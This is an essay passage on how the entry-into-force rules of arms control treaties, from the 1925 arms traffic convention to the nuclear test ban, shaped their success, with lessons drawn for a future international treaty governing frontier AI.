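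In August 1935 the French foreign ministry, as depositary, ruled that the American ratification could not count towards the fourteen required ratifications until its condition was met, as Marriner, the American chargé d'affaires, reported in *The Chargé in France (Marriner) to the Secretary of State*. The following year a French official told the American embassy that the League of Nations secretariat read the rule as requiring fourteen ratifications "without reservation". France was only holding the conditional ratifications of the British Empire, Australia, Denmark, France and Sweden for safekeeping, according to Straus, in *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State*.

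Those five may have decided whether the convention took effect. In 1934 Anthony Eden, then a British minister, put the number of effective ratifications and accessions at nine, according to Hansard (1934), so five more would have made fourteen. In September 1939, as war began in Europe, the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)* noted that too few states had ever ratified the convention for it to take effect.

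The entry-into-force conditions only partly explain why the convention never took effect. Fourteen arms-importing countries could have met the threshold without any major producer, but most importers chose not to ratify. The Greek delegation at Geneva had warned that the convention would create a "condominium" of the great arms-producing powers, leaving smaller countries at their mercy and exposing the smaller countries' defence secrets. Importers feared dependence on exporters, exporters worried about losing sales to competitors, and no entry-into-force rule could have removed both objections.

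A better rule could still have dealt with states waiting for each other to ratify. If the convention had entered into force only once all the main producers had ratified, Britain could have ratified in 1926 at no risk, since it would not have been bound until the others had ratified too. The Geneva Protocol against gas warfare, which came out of the same conference, dealt with the problem by binding each state only towards others that had also ratified. It had no threshold and was in force by 1928. That solution suits a ban on using a weapon against other parties but not a cap on AI training, because a country cannot train a model that is dangerous only to non-parties.

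### The mine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines. Canada and other like-minded governments negotiated it outside the usual United Nations forum, where the major military powers could have blocked it. Article 17 set its entry into force for the first day of the sixth month after the month of the fortieth ratification. Burkina Faso became the fortieth state to ratify in September 1998, and the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, only fifteen months after it opened for signature. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which together held most of the world's mines, did not join.

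Some states outside the treaty follow parts of it. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost stopped, and about a dozen countries still produce them or keep the right to, down from more than fifty before the ban. The United States has not used them on a large scale since the 1991 Gulf War. In 2014 it said it would not use them outside the Korean peninsula and would otherwise follow the treaty's main rules.

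It is less clear that the treaty's entry into force caused these changes. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992. Egypt, Israel and the United States, none of them parties, had all ended production by the time the treaty opened for signature. The public campaign that led to the treaty had already persuaded these governments to restrict mines. The treaty is a more plausible cause of what its own parties did, because it gave them four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land. They have destroyed more than fifty million mines.

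The restraint of states outside the treaty has also proved easy to reverse. American policy has changed from one president to the next, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. Russia has laid huge numbers of these mines there since its invasion in 2022.

Five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice of withdrawal in the summer of 2025, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under article 20 a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't provide for.

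Few of the treaty's more than 160 members have withdrawn, but those that did were the ones the ban had come to disadvantage most. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. It then faced a hostile neighbour that had never given up its own. Finland accepted a military disadvantage for the sake of a norm only while the danger seemed remote.

### The nuclear weapons ban

In July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. Under article 15, the treaty would enter into force ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. Honduras was the fiftieth state to ratify, in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

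The nuclear powers have rejected the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons from the start. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France announced that they never intended to join. In 2018 Russia and China joined them in a statement that also denied that the treaty could create customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through general practice. Customary law is the main way the treaty could gain legal influence over states that don't join it.

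The United States nevertheless took entry into force seriously. As the total approached fifty in 2020, it wrote to governments that had ratified and urged them to withdraw their ratifications. American officials evidently thought the treaty could do some political damage to nuclear deterrence once it was law. But no nuclear-armed state has given up weapons because of it, and China's arsenal has grown quickly since 2021.

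Its parties gave up very little, because almost all of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The new treaty mostly added bans on helping or hosting the nuclear powers. It has been much harder to win over countries for which those bans would matter, such as NATO members, which rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence.

### Does early entry build a norm?

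Supporters of early entry into force argue that a treaty can influence states that have not joined it. Once it is in force, its parties meet regularly, publish reports and have officials responsible for carrying it out. A weapon that most of the world has outlawed becomes embarrassing to own, and companies and banks may stop dealing with its makers. Holdouts may then change their conduct and ratify later. Advocates of a protocol on autonomous weapons make much the same case for starting without the United States and Russia.

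Critics argue that a treaty that only counts ratifications attracts the states with the least to give up. Its membership can grow every year while it covers almost no weapons, and the long list of parties makes it look more successful than it is. This describes the nuclear ban well but the mine ban less well, since many parties to the mine ban had stockpiles and destroyed them.

Whether a treaty changes the behavior of holdouts seems to depend more on how much they value what it bans than on how soon it enters into force. Most armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, and photographs of injured children made the mines hard to defend in public. Nuclear-armed governments regard their weapons as essential to national survival, and the treaty banning those weapons has not persuaded them to disarm. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, because its owners expect large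 economic and military gains from it. A training run that crosses a legal limit also produces no visible victims.

The argument for early entry into force is therefore stronger for an agreement on particular uses of AI than for a cap on training. Governments might give up those uses with little loss, and the public could learn to condemn them, whereas a training cap would put any middle-ranking AI power that joined early in Finland's position. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a count threshold is more promising when the leading powers already support the text and the first members include enough of their trading partners to make delay expensive.

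## Arms control treaties that named the powers that had to join

Several other arms control treaties could take effect only after certain named powers ratified them. When those powers were few and had written the treaty themselves, it usually took effect within two years, and in one case within ten weeks. Treaties that needed ratification by ten or more particular states mostly took far longer, and one never took effect.

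### Five navies, then three

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Under Article XXIV (National Library of New Zealand copy), it would take effect "on the date of the deposit of all the ratifications", so any of the five could block it by not ratifying. They signed it on 6 February 1922, and it entered into force on 17 August 1923, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*.

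France caused much of that eighteen-month wait. Its delegates had accepted a ratio of 1.75 in these ships, against 5 each for Britain and the United States. The Spectator (1923) thought that Prime Minister Raymond Poincaré had struggled to convince the French public and naval experts that the ratio was wise. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Notes on International Affairs from February 23 to March 23* (1923), the French parliament's foreign affairs committee received its official report on the treaty only in March 1923, after many postponements.

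Yet the treaty required little of France in the short term. According to Papers Past's *The Naval Treat*, neither France nor Italy had to scrap any ships, while the United States had to scrap 26, including 11 still under construction. Japan delayed dismantling its own ships because France had not ratified, so France was holding back the three powers that had agreed to give up the most.

Some disarmament began before the treaty took effect. Britain had already made 18 old ships unfit for war and sold 17 of them, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Turning Battleships Into Scrap-Heaps*. Japan had suspended work on its new capital ships since the signing and removed the guns from nine obsolete ones. Both governments were confident enough to take some steps early but left others until the treaty bound everyone.

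According to a message from Tokyo at the start of July 1923, Japan would propose a three-power agreement to enforce the limits without waiting for France. The State Department had received no such proposal and still hoped France would ratify, according to The Press' *Washington Naval Treaty* (1923). A few days later, Papers Past reported that American officials were inclined to support such an agreement if France refused. The French Chamber of Deputies approved the treaty that same week, and the Senate then approved it by 287 votes to 3. The threat of being left out may have helped, but Poincaré reportedly already wanted parliament to ratify before its recess.

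Poincaré also assured the deputies that the limits on capital ships left France free to build cruisers and submarines, and France recorded a reservation when it ratified. American officials had worried that French changes to the treaty would force the US Senate to reconsider it. When every power must ratify, the last one can reopen questions the others thought they had settled.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 dealt with this problem by removing two of the vetoes. France refused Italy's demand for equal tonnage, so neither country agreed to the treaty's new limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The other three powers put these limits in Part III, which bound only themselves.

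Article 24 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, also in papers at the National Library of New Zealand, required ratification by the United States, Japan and every member of the British Commonwealth named in the treaty before it could take effect. France and Italy could ratify at any time and would then be bound by only some parts of the treaty, including rules on submarine warfare and a pause in building battleships. According to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, article 1 still let the two countries build replacement ships that the Washington treaty had already allowed them.

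Under article 21, if shipbuilding by France, Italy or any other country outside Part III threatened one of the three powers, that power could exceed its own limits after notifying the other two, which could then increase theirs proportionately. This made it safer to begin with an incomplete group, but a large French or Italian building programme could have loosened the limits for all three.

The treaty took just over eight months to enter into force, less than half as long as its predecessor. In July, the Chancellor of the Exchequer told parliament that Britain planned to deposit its ratification together with those of the United States, Japan, India and the Dominions (Hansard, 1930). But the Irish Free State, which had almost no navy, did not ratify until 31 December 1930, two months after Australia, Canada and India. The treaty entered into force that day, according to the UK Parliament's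 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Article 24 required ratification by every member of the Commonwealth, so the "three-power" rule had given the Irish government a veto.

The same record dates the French and Italian ratifications to 6 November 1936, eight weeks before the limits expired. Even this may be wrong, since a protocol on submarine warfare signed that day noted that not all signatories had ratified the 1930 treaty. Either way, France and Italy stayed outside the treaty for nearly its whole term. Their absence weakened it without destroying it. Japan did much more damage by giving notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, after which both sets of limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The requirement that Japan ratify had ensured that it joined but could not prevent it from leaving.

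### Three nuclear powers in ten weeks

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it and called themselves the "original parties". Under article III, printed in Hansard (1963), it would enter into force "after its ratification by all the original parties". Other countries could join, but their ratifications did not affect the starting date.

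The three signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect 66 days later. The US Senate approved it on 24 September, and President John F. Kennedy ratified it on 7 October, three days before it took effect, according to NTI's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

The short list of required ratifiers helped the treaty take effect quickly, but so did its limited scope. Earlier talks on banning all tests had stalled over inspections, because it was hard to distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The three governments left underground tests out of the ban, so none of them had to admit inspectors and all could go on developing weapons. The treaty's speed is therefore weak evidence about how fast the same states would have ratified a full ban.

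France and China, the two other countries with serious nuclear weapons programmes, never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, mostly in Polynesia, and Australia and New Zealand sued it in the International Court of Justice over the fallout. Together, France and China carried out more than sixty atmospheric tests after the treaty took effect.

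Still, the treaty greatly reduced the fallout. Its original parties had already carried out more than 400 atmospheric tests, compared with four by France and none by China. Fallout accumulates with each test, so stopping the three largest sources removed most of it, even though France and China tested in the atmosphere afterward. Their absence did more damage to the treaty's other purpose, slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, because China became a nuclear power about a year after the treaty took effect.

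An agreement to prevent superintelligence would benefit less from partial membership than the test ban. If the danger comes from a single system, one developer outside the treaty can cause all of it. A rule that named only the United States and China could still gain time until other developers caught up, which Scher and colleagues estimate would take a couple of years. A treaty against harms that accumulate with each use, such as automated cyberattacks, would be more like the test ban, because partial membership could still prevent some of the harm.

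Each of the three original parties also kept a veto over amendments after the treaty entered into force. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of parties, including all three of them, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. In 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed turning the treaty into a ban on all tests. They gathered enough support to force a conference, which met in 1991. More than a hundred countries had joined the treaty by then, but the United States and Britain opposed the amendment and it failed.

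### Naming some states and counting others

Other treaties could enter into force only after both a few named powers and a broader group of states had joined. Drafters have written this kind of two-part threshold in several ways.

| Treaty | States that had to ratify | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 18, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States | October 1956 | July 1957 |
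| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Treaty on Open Skies | 20, including Canada, Hungary and every state with a large quota of overflights | March 1992 | January 2002 |

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) required at least three of five named states to join before it could enter into force, so none of the five had a veto. Canada, France and Britain could have met that requirement without the United States or the Soviet Union. All five joined, and the statute entered into force after nine months. Mainland China, the most important absentee, joined only in 1984, and the agency had no role in its nuclear programme until then.

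This quick start is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a treaty that restricted them. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed the agency in 1953 largely to share the civilian benefits of nuclear technology. Membership offered expertise and materials, and did not by itself require the nuclear powers to give up any weapons or open their sites to inspectors. The statute also set up a preparatory commission as soon as it opened for signature, so organising could start before the agency legally existed.

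Guterres has supported an AI body modelled on the IAEA. If its treaty named the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan, and required any three of them to ratify, the body could start without either of the leading AI powers. That might be acceptable for a forum that shares safety research, but a treaty creating an agency to inspect frontier data centres would have to require ratification by both the United States and China.

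The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not enter into force until its named depositaries, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, had ratified it. This took twenty months. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the US Senate's approval until March 1969. The two superpowers deposited their ratifications on the same day in March 1970, so neither had to be bound before the other.

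The treaty let these three states keep their nuclear weapons and was mainly meant to stop other countries from acquiring any. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out, and all four either already had nuclear weapons or went on to build them. France and China, which had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature, did not join until 1992. West Germany and Japan, both able to build a bomb, signed but did not ratify until 1975 and 1976 respectively.

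India, Israel and Pakistan have still not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their absence has done serious damage. Requiring them to ratify would have been worse, because any one of them could then have kept the treaty from ever taking effect. Instead, it took effect among the states willing to join, and nearly every other country gradually followed, including South Africa, which gave up its bombs and joined in 1991. The requirement for forty additional ratifications also assured the early members that they were not renouncing nuclear weapons almost alone, though it did not guarantee that their own rivals were among the forty.

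An AI agreement meant to prevent more countries from developing dangerous systems would face a similar choice. It could require only the current leaders to ratify before it took effect, even though the participation of potential newcomers would matter just as much. The leaders would then need other ways to persuade the newcomers to join, such as offering access to chips. Similar incentives worked for most countries in the nuclear case, but not for those that believed they needed nuclear weapons for their security.

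### Open Skies and its overflight quotas

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its parties fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Each state has a "passive quota", the number of flights it must accept every year, based roughly on the size of its territory. Article XVII, in the text published by the Government of Canada, says the treaty would enter into force 60 days after the deposit of 20 ratifications, including those of the two depositaries and of every state with a passive quota of eight or more.

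This is the closest that a major arms control treaty has come to a weighted threshold. The negotiators wanted to guarantee that the treaty would not enter into force without the largest participants, according to an official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIII*. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus jointly. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and Ukraine had 12 each. Norway, with seven, fell just below the cut-off. Hungary had only four but still had to ratify because it was a depositary, which brought the number of states with a veto to eleven.

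The rule used the quotas to draw up a capability list of states that had to ratify, like the one in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, rather than adding the quotas up. Ukraine could therefore block the treaty just as the United States could, even though its quota was less than a third as large.

The Treaty on Open Skies received its twentieth ratification on 28 June 1995, when Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all deposited theirs. The number of ratifications alone would have put it into force in August 1995. But Ukraine ratified in April 2000, and Russia and Belarus on 2 November 2001, according to the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. The treaty took effect on 1 January 2002, almost ten years after it was signed.

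A true weighted threshold could have produced either result, depending on the percentage required. The quotas in the treaty's annex add up to 225. By the end of June 1995 every state with a quota had ratified except Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, so the ratifying states held 171, or 76 per cent. Ukraine's ratification raised this to just over 81 per cent.

| Rule | Date the ratifications would have met it | Could start without Russia? |
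|---|---|---|
| 20 ratifications only | June 1995 | yes |
| 75 per cent of quotas | June 1995 | yes |
| 80 per cent of quotas | April 2000 | yes |
| 85 per cent of quotas | November 2001 | no |
| the actual rule | November 2001 | no |

A threshold of 85 per cent would have given a veto only to the United States and to Russia and Belarus jointly, each side with 18.7 per cent. Ukraine, Turkey and the five other states with quotas of 12 would have lost theirs. This would not have helped, because Russia was the last to ratify, but it would have removed several other possible causes of delay.

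The negotiators of the Open Skies Treaty were right to insist that Russia join, even though this meant a long wait. A lower percentage would have brought the treaty into force sooner but made it nearly useless. Sokov (2021) notes in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* that NATO members had agreed not to fly over each other. In the first distribution of flights, the United States received eight over Russia and Belarus and one over Ukraine that it had to share with Canada. Without Russia and Belarus, it would have had only the shared flight.

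Many Russians saw the Open Skies Treaty as legalised spying, according to Sokov. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Duma Approves Open Skies Treaty* reported that cost was another obstacle, and that Russia had increased the cost by insisting that foreign observers use Russian planes. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved the treaty by 281 votes to 103 in April 2001. Belarus had said that it would act only after Russia, so Russia's delay in effect held up Belarus too.

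During the wait, the signatories applied some articles provisionally. These let them exchange notifications and set up the treaty's commission, which first met nine days after the signing. The provisional articles did not include the main duty, to accept overflights. Governments arranged trial flights instead, and by Sokov's count had carried out about 400 by the time the treaty entered into force. Russia took part, and Sokov thinks this helped show Moscow the treaty's usefulness at a time when Russia had fewer working surveillance satellites.

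Trial flights gave governments experience and some of the transparency they wanted, but no permanent right to continue them. They may also have made ratification less urgent, since Russia could take part while keeping the option to stop. Practice inspections of a few data centres would be a comparable first step for an AI agreement. They would test the procedures and might reassure a reluctant parliament, but they could not confirm that a country had no other large data centres.

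The two states with the largest quotas have since left Open Skies. The United States withdrew in November 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia followed in December 2021. More than thirty states remain parties, although the treaty could not have entered into force without those two. When a party gives notice of withdrawal, the depositaries must call a conference to consider the effects, but article XV does not end the treaty or release the other parties.

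### When everyone had to ratify

Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and was to enter into force ten days after all 22 had ratified it. After the Soviet Union broke up, eight of its successor states inherited parts of its obligations, which raised the number of ratifications needed to 29. Some of these had to come from governments that were only a few months old.

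At a summit in Helsinki in July 1992, the signatories agreed to apply the whole treaty provisionally from 17 July, before the last of them had ratified it. Inspections began, and the forty months allowed for destroying surplus weapons started that summer. The remaining states ratified in the autumn, and the treaty formally entered into force on 9 November 1992, almost two years after the signing. The parties went on to destroy more than 50,000 weapons.

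Provisional application worked well here because the missing governments had accepted the treaty and needed only time to ratify it. It was also short, so no state had to comply for long without knowing whether the others would ratify. It would have been much less useful if a state with one of the large armies had been unwilling to join.

The parties signed an adapted version of the CFE treaty in Istanbul in November 1999. It replaced limits for two blocs, one of which no longer existed, with limits for each country. It could enter into force only after all 30 parties ratified it, and it never did. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan ratified it. Ukraine's parliament approved it too, but Ukraine did not deposit its ratification. NATO members refused to ratify until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as they believed it had promised to do at Istanbul.

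The failure left the older limits in place and kept the Baltic states out, because the original treaty had no procedure for admitting them. Russia complained about both problems, suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. NATO members then suspended the treaty too.

The requirement that every state ratify mattered less here than the political condition that a large group of governments attached to ratification. A lower threshold would not have solved a dispute between Russia and an entire alliance. If the treaty had required only 20 ratifications, for example, NATO members could still have prevented entry into force by staying out together, and a treaty without them would have been pointless for Russia anyway.

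The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991, and it was to enter into force when they exchanged ratifications. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, leaving its long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. A protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992 made all four states parties alongside the United States and required each of them to ratify the treaty.

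Ukraine was the last obstacle to START I's entry into force. It had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved the treaty with so many conditions that the United States and Russia rejected the ratification. Russia would not exchange ratifications until the other three successor states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

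Ukraine used this veto to bargain. In January 1994 it agreed to give up the warheads in return for reactor fuel, American financial aid and promises to respect its borders. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that December, and START I entered into force the same day, more than three years after it was signed. The promises about Ukraine's borders did not prevent Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014 or invading the rest of the country in 2022.

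A two-state AI treaty could change in the same way before it took effect, if a third country acquired a frontier capability or a company moved its largest data centres abroad. The original parties could bring the newcomer in, as at Lisbon, but this would give it a veto, which it could use to demand concessions. Leaving it out might be quicker, but the original parties would then be accepting limits that the newcomer did not.

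### Letting states waive the conditions

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which prohibits nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, opened for signature in February 1967 with some of the most demanding conditions for entry into force. Under article 28, it would take full effect only when every eligible state in the region had ratified it, outside powers with territories there had accepted its rules, the nuclear powers had promised to respect the zone, and the parties had concluded inspection agreements with the IAEA. Cuba, the last state in the region to ratify, did so in 2002, thirty-five years after the treaty opened for signature.

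The same article let any state waive these conditions, in whole or in part, by a declaration attached to its ratification. The treaty then took effect for that state without waiting for the rest. Mexico ratified with a waiver in 1967 and El Salvador in April 1968. This put the treaty into force between them fourteen months after it opened for signature. Once it was in force for eleven states, they could set up a regional agency to oversee it, and the agency began work in 1969.

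The Treaty of Tlatelolco set strict conditions for entry into force but let each government waive them for itself. This was almost the reverse of the Geneva arms traffic convention, which required only a set number of ratifications and to which governments added their own conditions. Under Tlatelolco, a cautious state could ratify and wait for its neighbours, while a willing one could begin at once, and everybody knew which states were bound.

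Most ratifying states used the waiver, but Brazil and Argentina, the two countries that mattered most, did not. Brazil ratified in 1968 without waiving the conditions, so the treaty did not bind it. Argentina signed but did not ratify. Both had nuclear programmes with facilities outside international inspection. For more than twenty years, the treaty mainly restrained countries with no prospect of building a bomb. It still had some value for those countries, because each gained a neighbour's legal promise in return for its own.

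An AI treaty could take the same form, with a training cap that takes effect once the United States and China join, or earlier for any state that waives that condition. France, for example, could approve the treaty but keep the condition, so that it wouldn't be bound before its rivals, while smaller countries could waive it and start work on inspections. The waiver would put no direct pressure on the two powers to join. Other changes led Argentina and Brazil to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force for themselves in 1994. They had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, begun visiting each other's nuclear sites, and agreed on joint inspections in 1991.

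## The nuclear test ban and its list of 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996. *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) reports that 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it by August 2026. It is still not in force because all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 must ratify it, and nine have not. Unlike the Treaty of Tlatelolco, it has no waiver that would let willing states bring it into force among themselves.

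### How the negotiators drew up the list

Annex 2 lists every state that met three conditions in 1996. Each was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June. Each formally took part in that year's session. Each also appeared in either the IAEA's directory of countries with nuclear power reactors or its directory of those with research reactors.

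The negotiators chose these neutral-looking conditions to put particular states on the list. Several nuclear powers insisted that the treaty take effect only after ratification by all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and by India, Israel and Pakistan, the three "threshold states" outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that probably had a nuclear weapons capability. Other governments rejected a list of only those eight, or any list that seemed arbitrary. A condition based on nuclear reactors covered all eight and had at least an indirect connection with nuclear weapons, according to *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website.

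India and Pakistan had belonged to the Conference for years, but Israel joined only on 17 June 1996, as one of 23 new members that also included North Korea. The negotiators therefore set the cut-off date for the following day. If they had used the old membership, the list would have had 28 names, and neither Israel nor North Korea would have had a veto.

The condition about taking part in the 1996 session was meant to exclude Yugoslavia, which had broken up but still had an empty seat. Many states feared that listing it would imply they recognised the government in Belgrade as its only successor.

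A criterion meant to capture eight states therefore gave a veto to 36 others, most of which had no weapons programme. Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire were on the list because they had research reactors, which universities and hospitals use for teaching and making medical isotopes. Kazakhstan had a power reactor and the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, but it was not on the list because it did not belong to the Conference. A list of AI powers based on the location of large data centres could likewise include countries that only provide land and electricity to foreign companies.

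### Who wanted all 44, and why India refused

Early in the talks, states had a dozen proposed formulas for entry into force to consider, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the negotiations. The proposals ranged from a simple number of ratifications to a requirement that every state with nuclear facilities join. Johnson, who monitored the negotiations for a group of campaigning organisations, writes in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* that Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt argued most vocally for the strict rule the treaty ended up with. Most governments, she writes, wanted the treaty to enter into force early.

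The four states had different reasons for wanting a strict rule. Pakistan would join only if India did, and Egypt presumably wanted the same assurance about Israel. The rule protected Russia and Britain from giving up testing permanently while other nuclear-armed states stayed free to test.

India was one of the first countries to call for a test ban, in 1954. It turned against this one after May 1995, when the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended that treaty indefinitely. India thought the extension made the privileges of five nuclear powers permanent, including those of its rival China, which tested a nuclear weapon within days of the decision. India wanted the test ban to commit the five to eliminating their weapons by a fixed date, and they refused.

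India also objected to the entry-into-force clause itself, which it considered unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. This legal argument was weak, because the clause could not oblige India to ratify, and earlier treaties had also named states whose ratification was required for entry into force. But the powers named in the Washington treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had accepted that role, whereas Annex 2 named India against its will.

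India also called the clause coercive. Under Article XIV, if the treaty is not in force after three years, the states that have ratified it can meet regularly to agree on measures to speed up its entry into force. These measures must be consistent with international law, which rules out force or threats, but the meetings could still put considerable political pressure on a holdout, according to FAS's *Article XIV*. The clause also took away a compromise that might have suited India, which was to stay out of the treaty without blocking it. Indian officials have long said that India "would not stand in the way" of the treaty's entry into force, but because India is a listed state, the treaty cannot enter into force until India ratifies it.

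The Conference worked by consensus, so India's opposition blocked the text. Negotiations ended without agreement on 9 August 1996, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. Australia then took an identical draft to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The three votes against came from India, Bhutan and Libya. After the vote, India could still block the treaty's entry into force.

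Johnson partly blames mistakes and mismanagement in the final weeks for the overly rigid clause. Governments had committed to finishing by September 1996, a date that reflected the American election calendar, and ran out of time to address India's concerns.

### From four ratifications to 36, then 35

The treaty could have entered into force on 24 September 1998 if all 44 states had ratified it by 28 March. Only Austria, Japan, Peru and Slovakia had done so by then, according to the dates in the CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025). India and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in May 1998.

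By October 1999, 26 of the listed states had ratified the treaty. That month the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, well short of the two-thirds majority needed for approval. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating or keep its arsenal reliable without testing, according to The News' *CTBT the unfinished agenda*. Russia still ratified in June 2000, and nine other listed states followed between 2000 and 2012, bringing the total to 36.

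No listed state has ratified the treaty since Indonesia in 2012. President Barack Obama supported ratification but gave priority to a new strategic arms treaty with Russia, and his officials feared the effects of a second defeat in the Senate. North Korea, which has never signed, carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification. On 3 November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification to put itself in the same legal position as the United States, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. This reduced the number of ratifications among the 44 states to 35.

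| Missing states | Position |
|---|---|
| United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel | signed in 1996, never ratified |
| Russia | ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | never signed |

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people took this to mean nuclear explosions and others took it to mean missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that Trump gave the order to the Department of War, but the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and already does so in many ways. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

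Russia also threatened to resume testing. In November 2026 its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov urged the nuclear powers to keep their voluntary moratoria, but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*. Russia would respond in proportion if another country tested. Four days later, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

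### What works without entry into force

Much of the treaty's monitoring system already exists. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, which is building a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. When complete, the network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The stations record shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and check for radioactive particles and gases. By September 2025, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified.

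The network detected all of North Korea's tests. Robert Floyd, the Commission's head, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that it can now detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. That is half the size its designers aimed to detect and a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

Russia still sends data from its 32 facilities, the last of which it completed in December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification. But this cooperation remains provisional. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian military site at Nyonoksa, four Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting, and at least two sent nothing for days. NTI notes suspicions that Russia shut them down to hide radioactivity from the accident.

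National moratoria on testing have also lasted. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed the treaty, carried out all the confirmed explosions since it opened for signature.

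The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit for this. Russia and the United States had stopped testing by 1992, before negotiations began. France and China are better evidence of the treaty's influence, since both kept testing until 1996 and then stopped in order to sign. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention also obliges signatories not to defeat the treaty's purpose until it enters into force. These restraints are less secure than a treaty in force, because a government can end a moratorium just by announcing it.

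### What doesn't work

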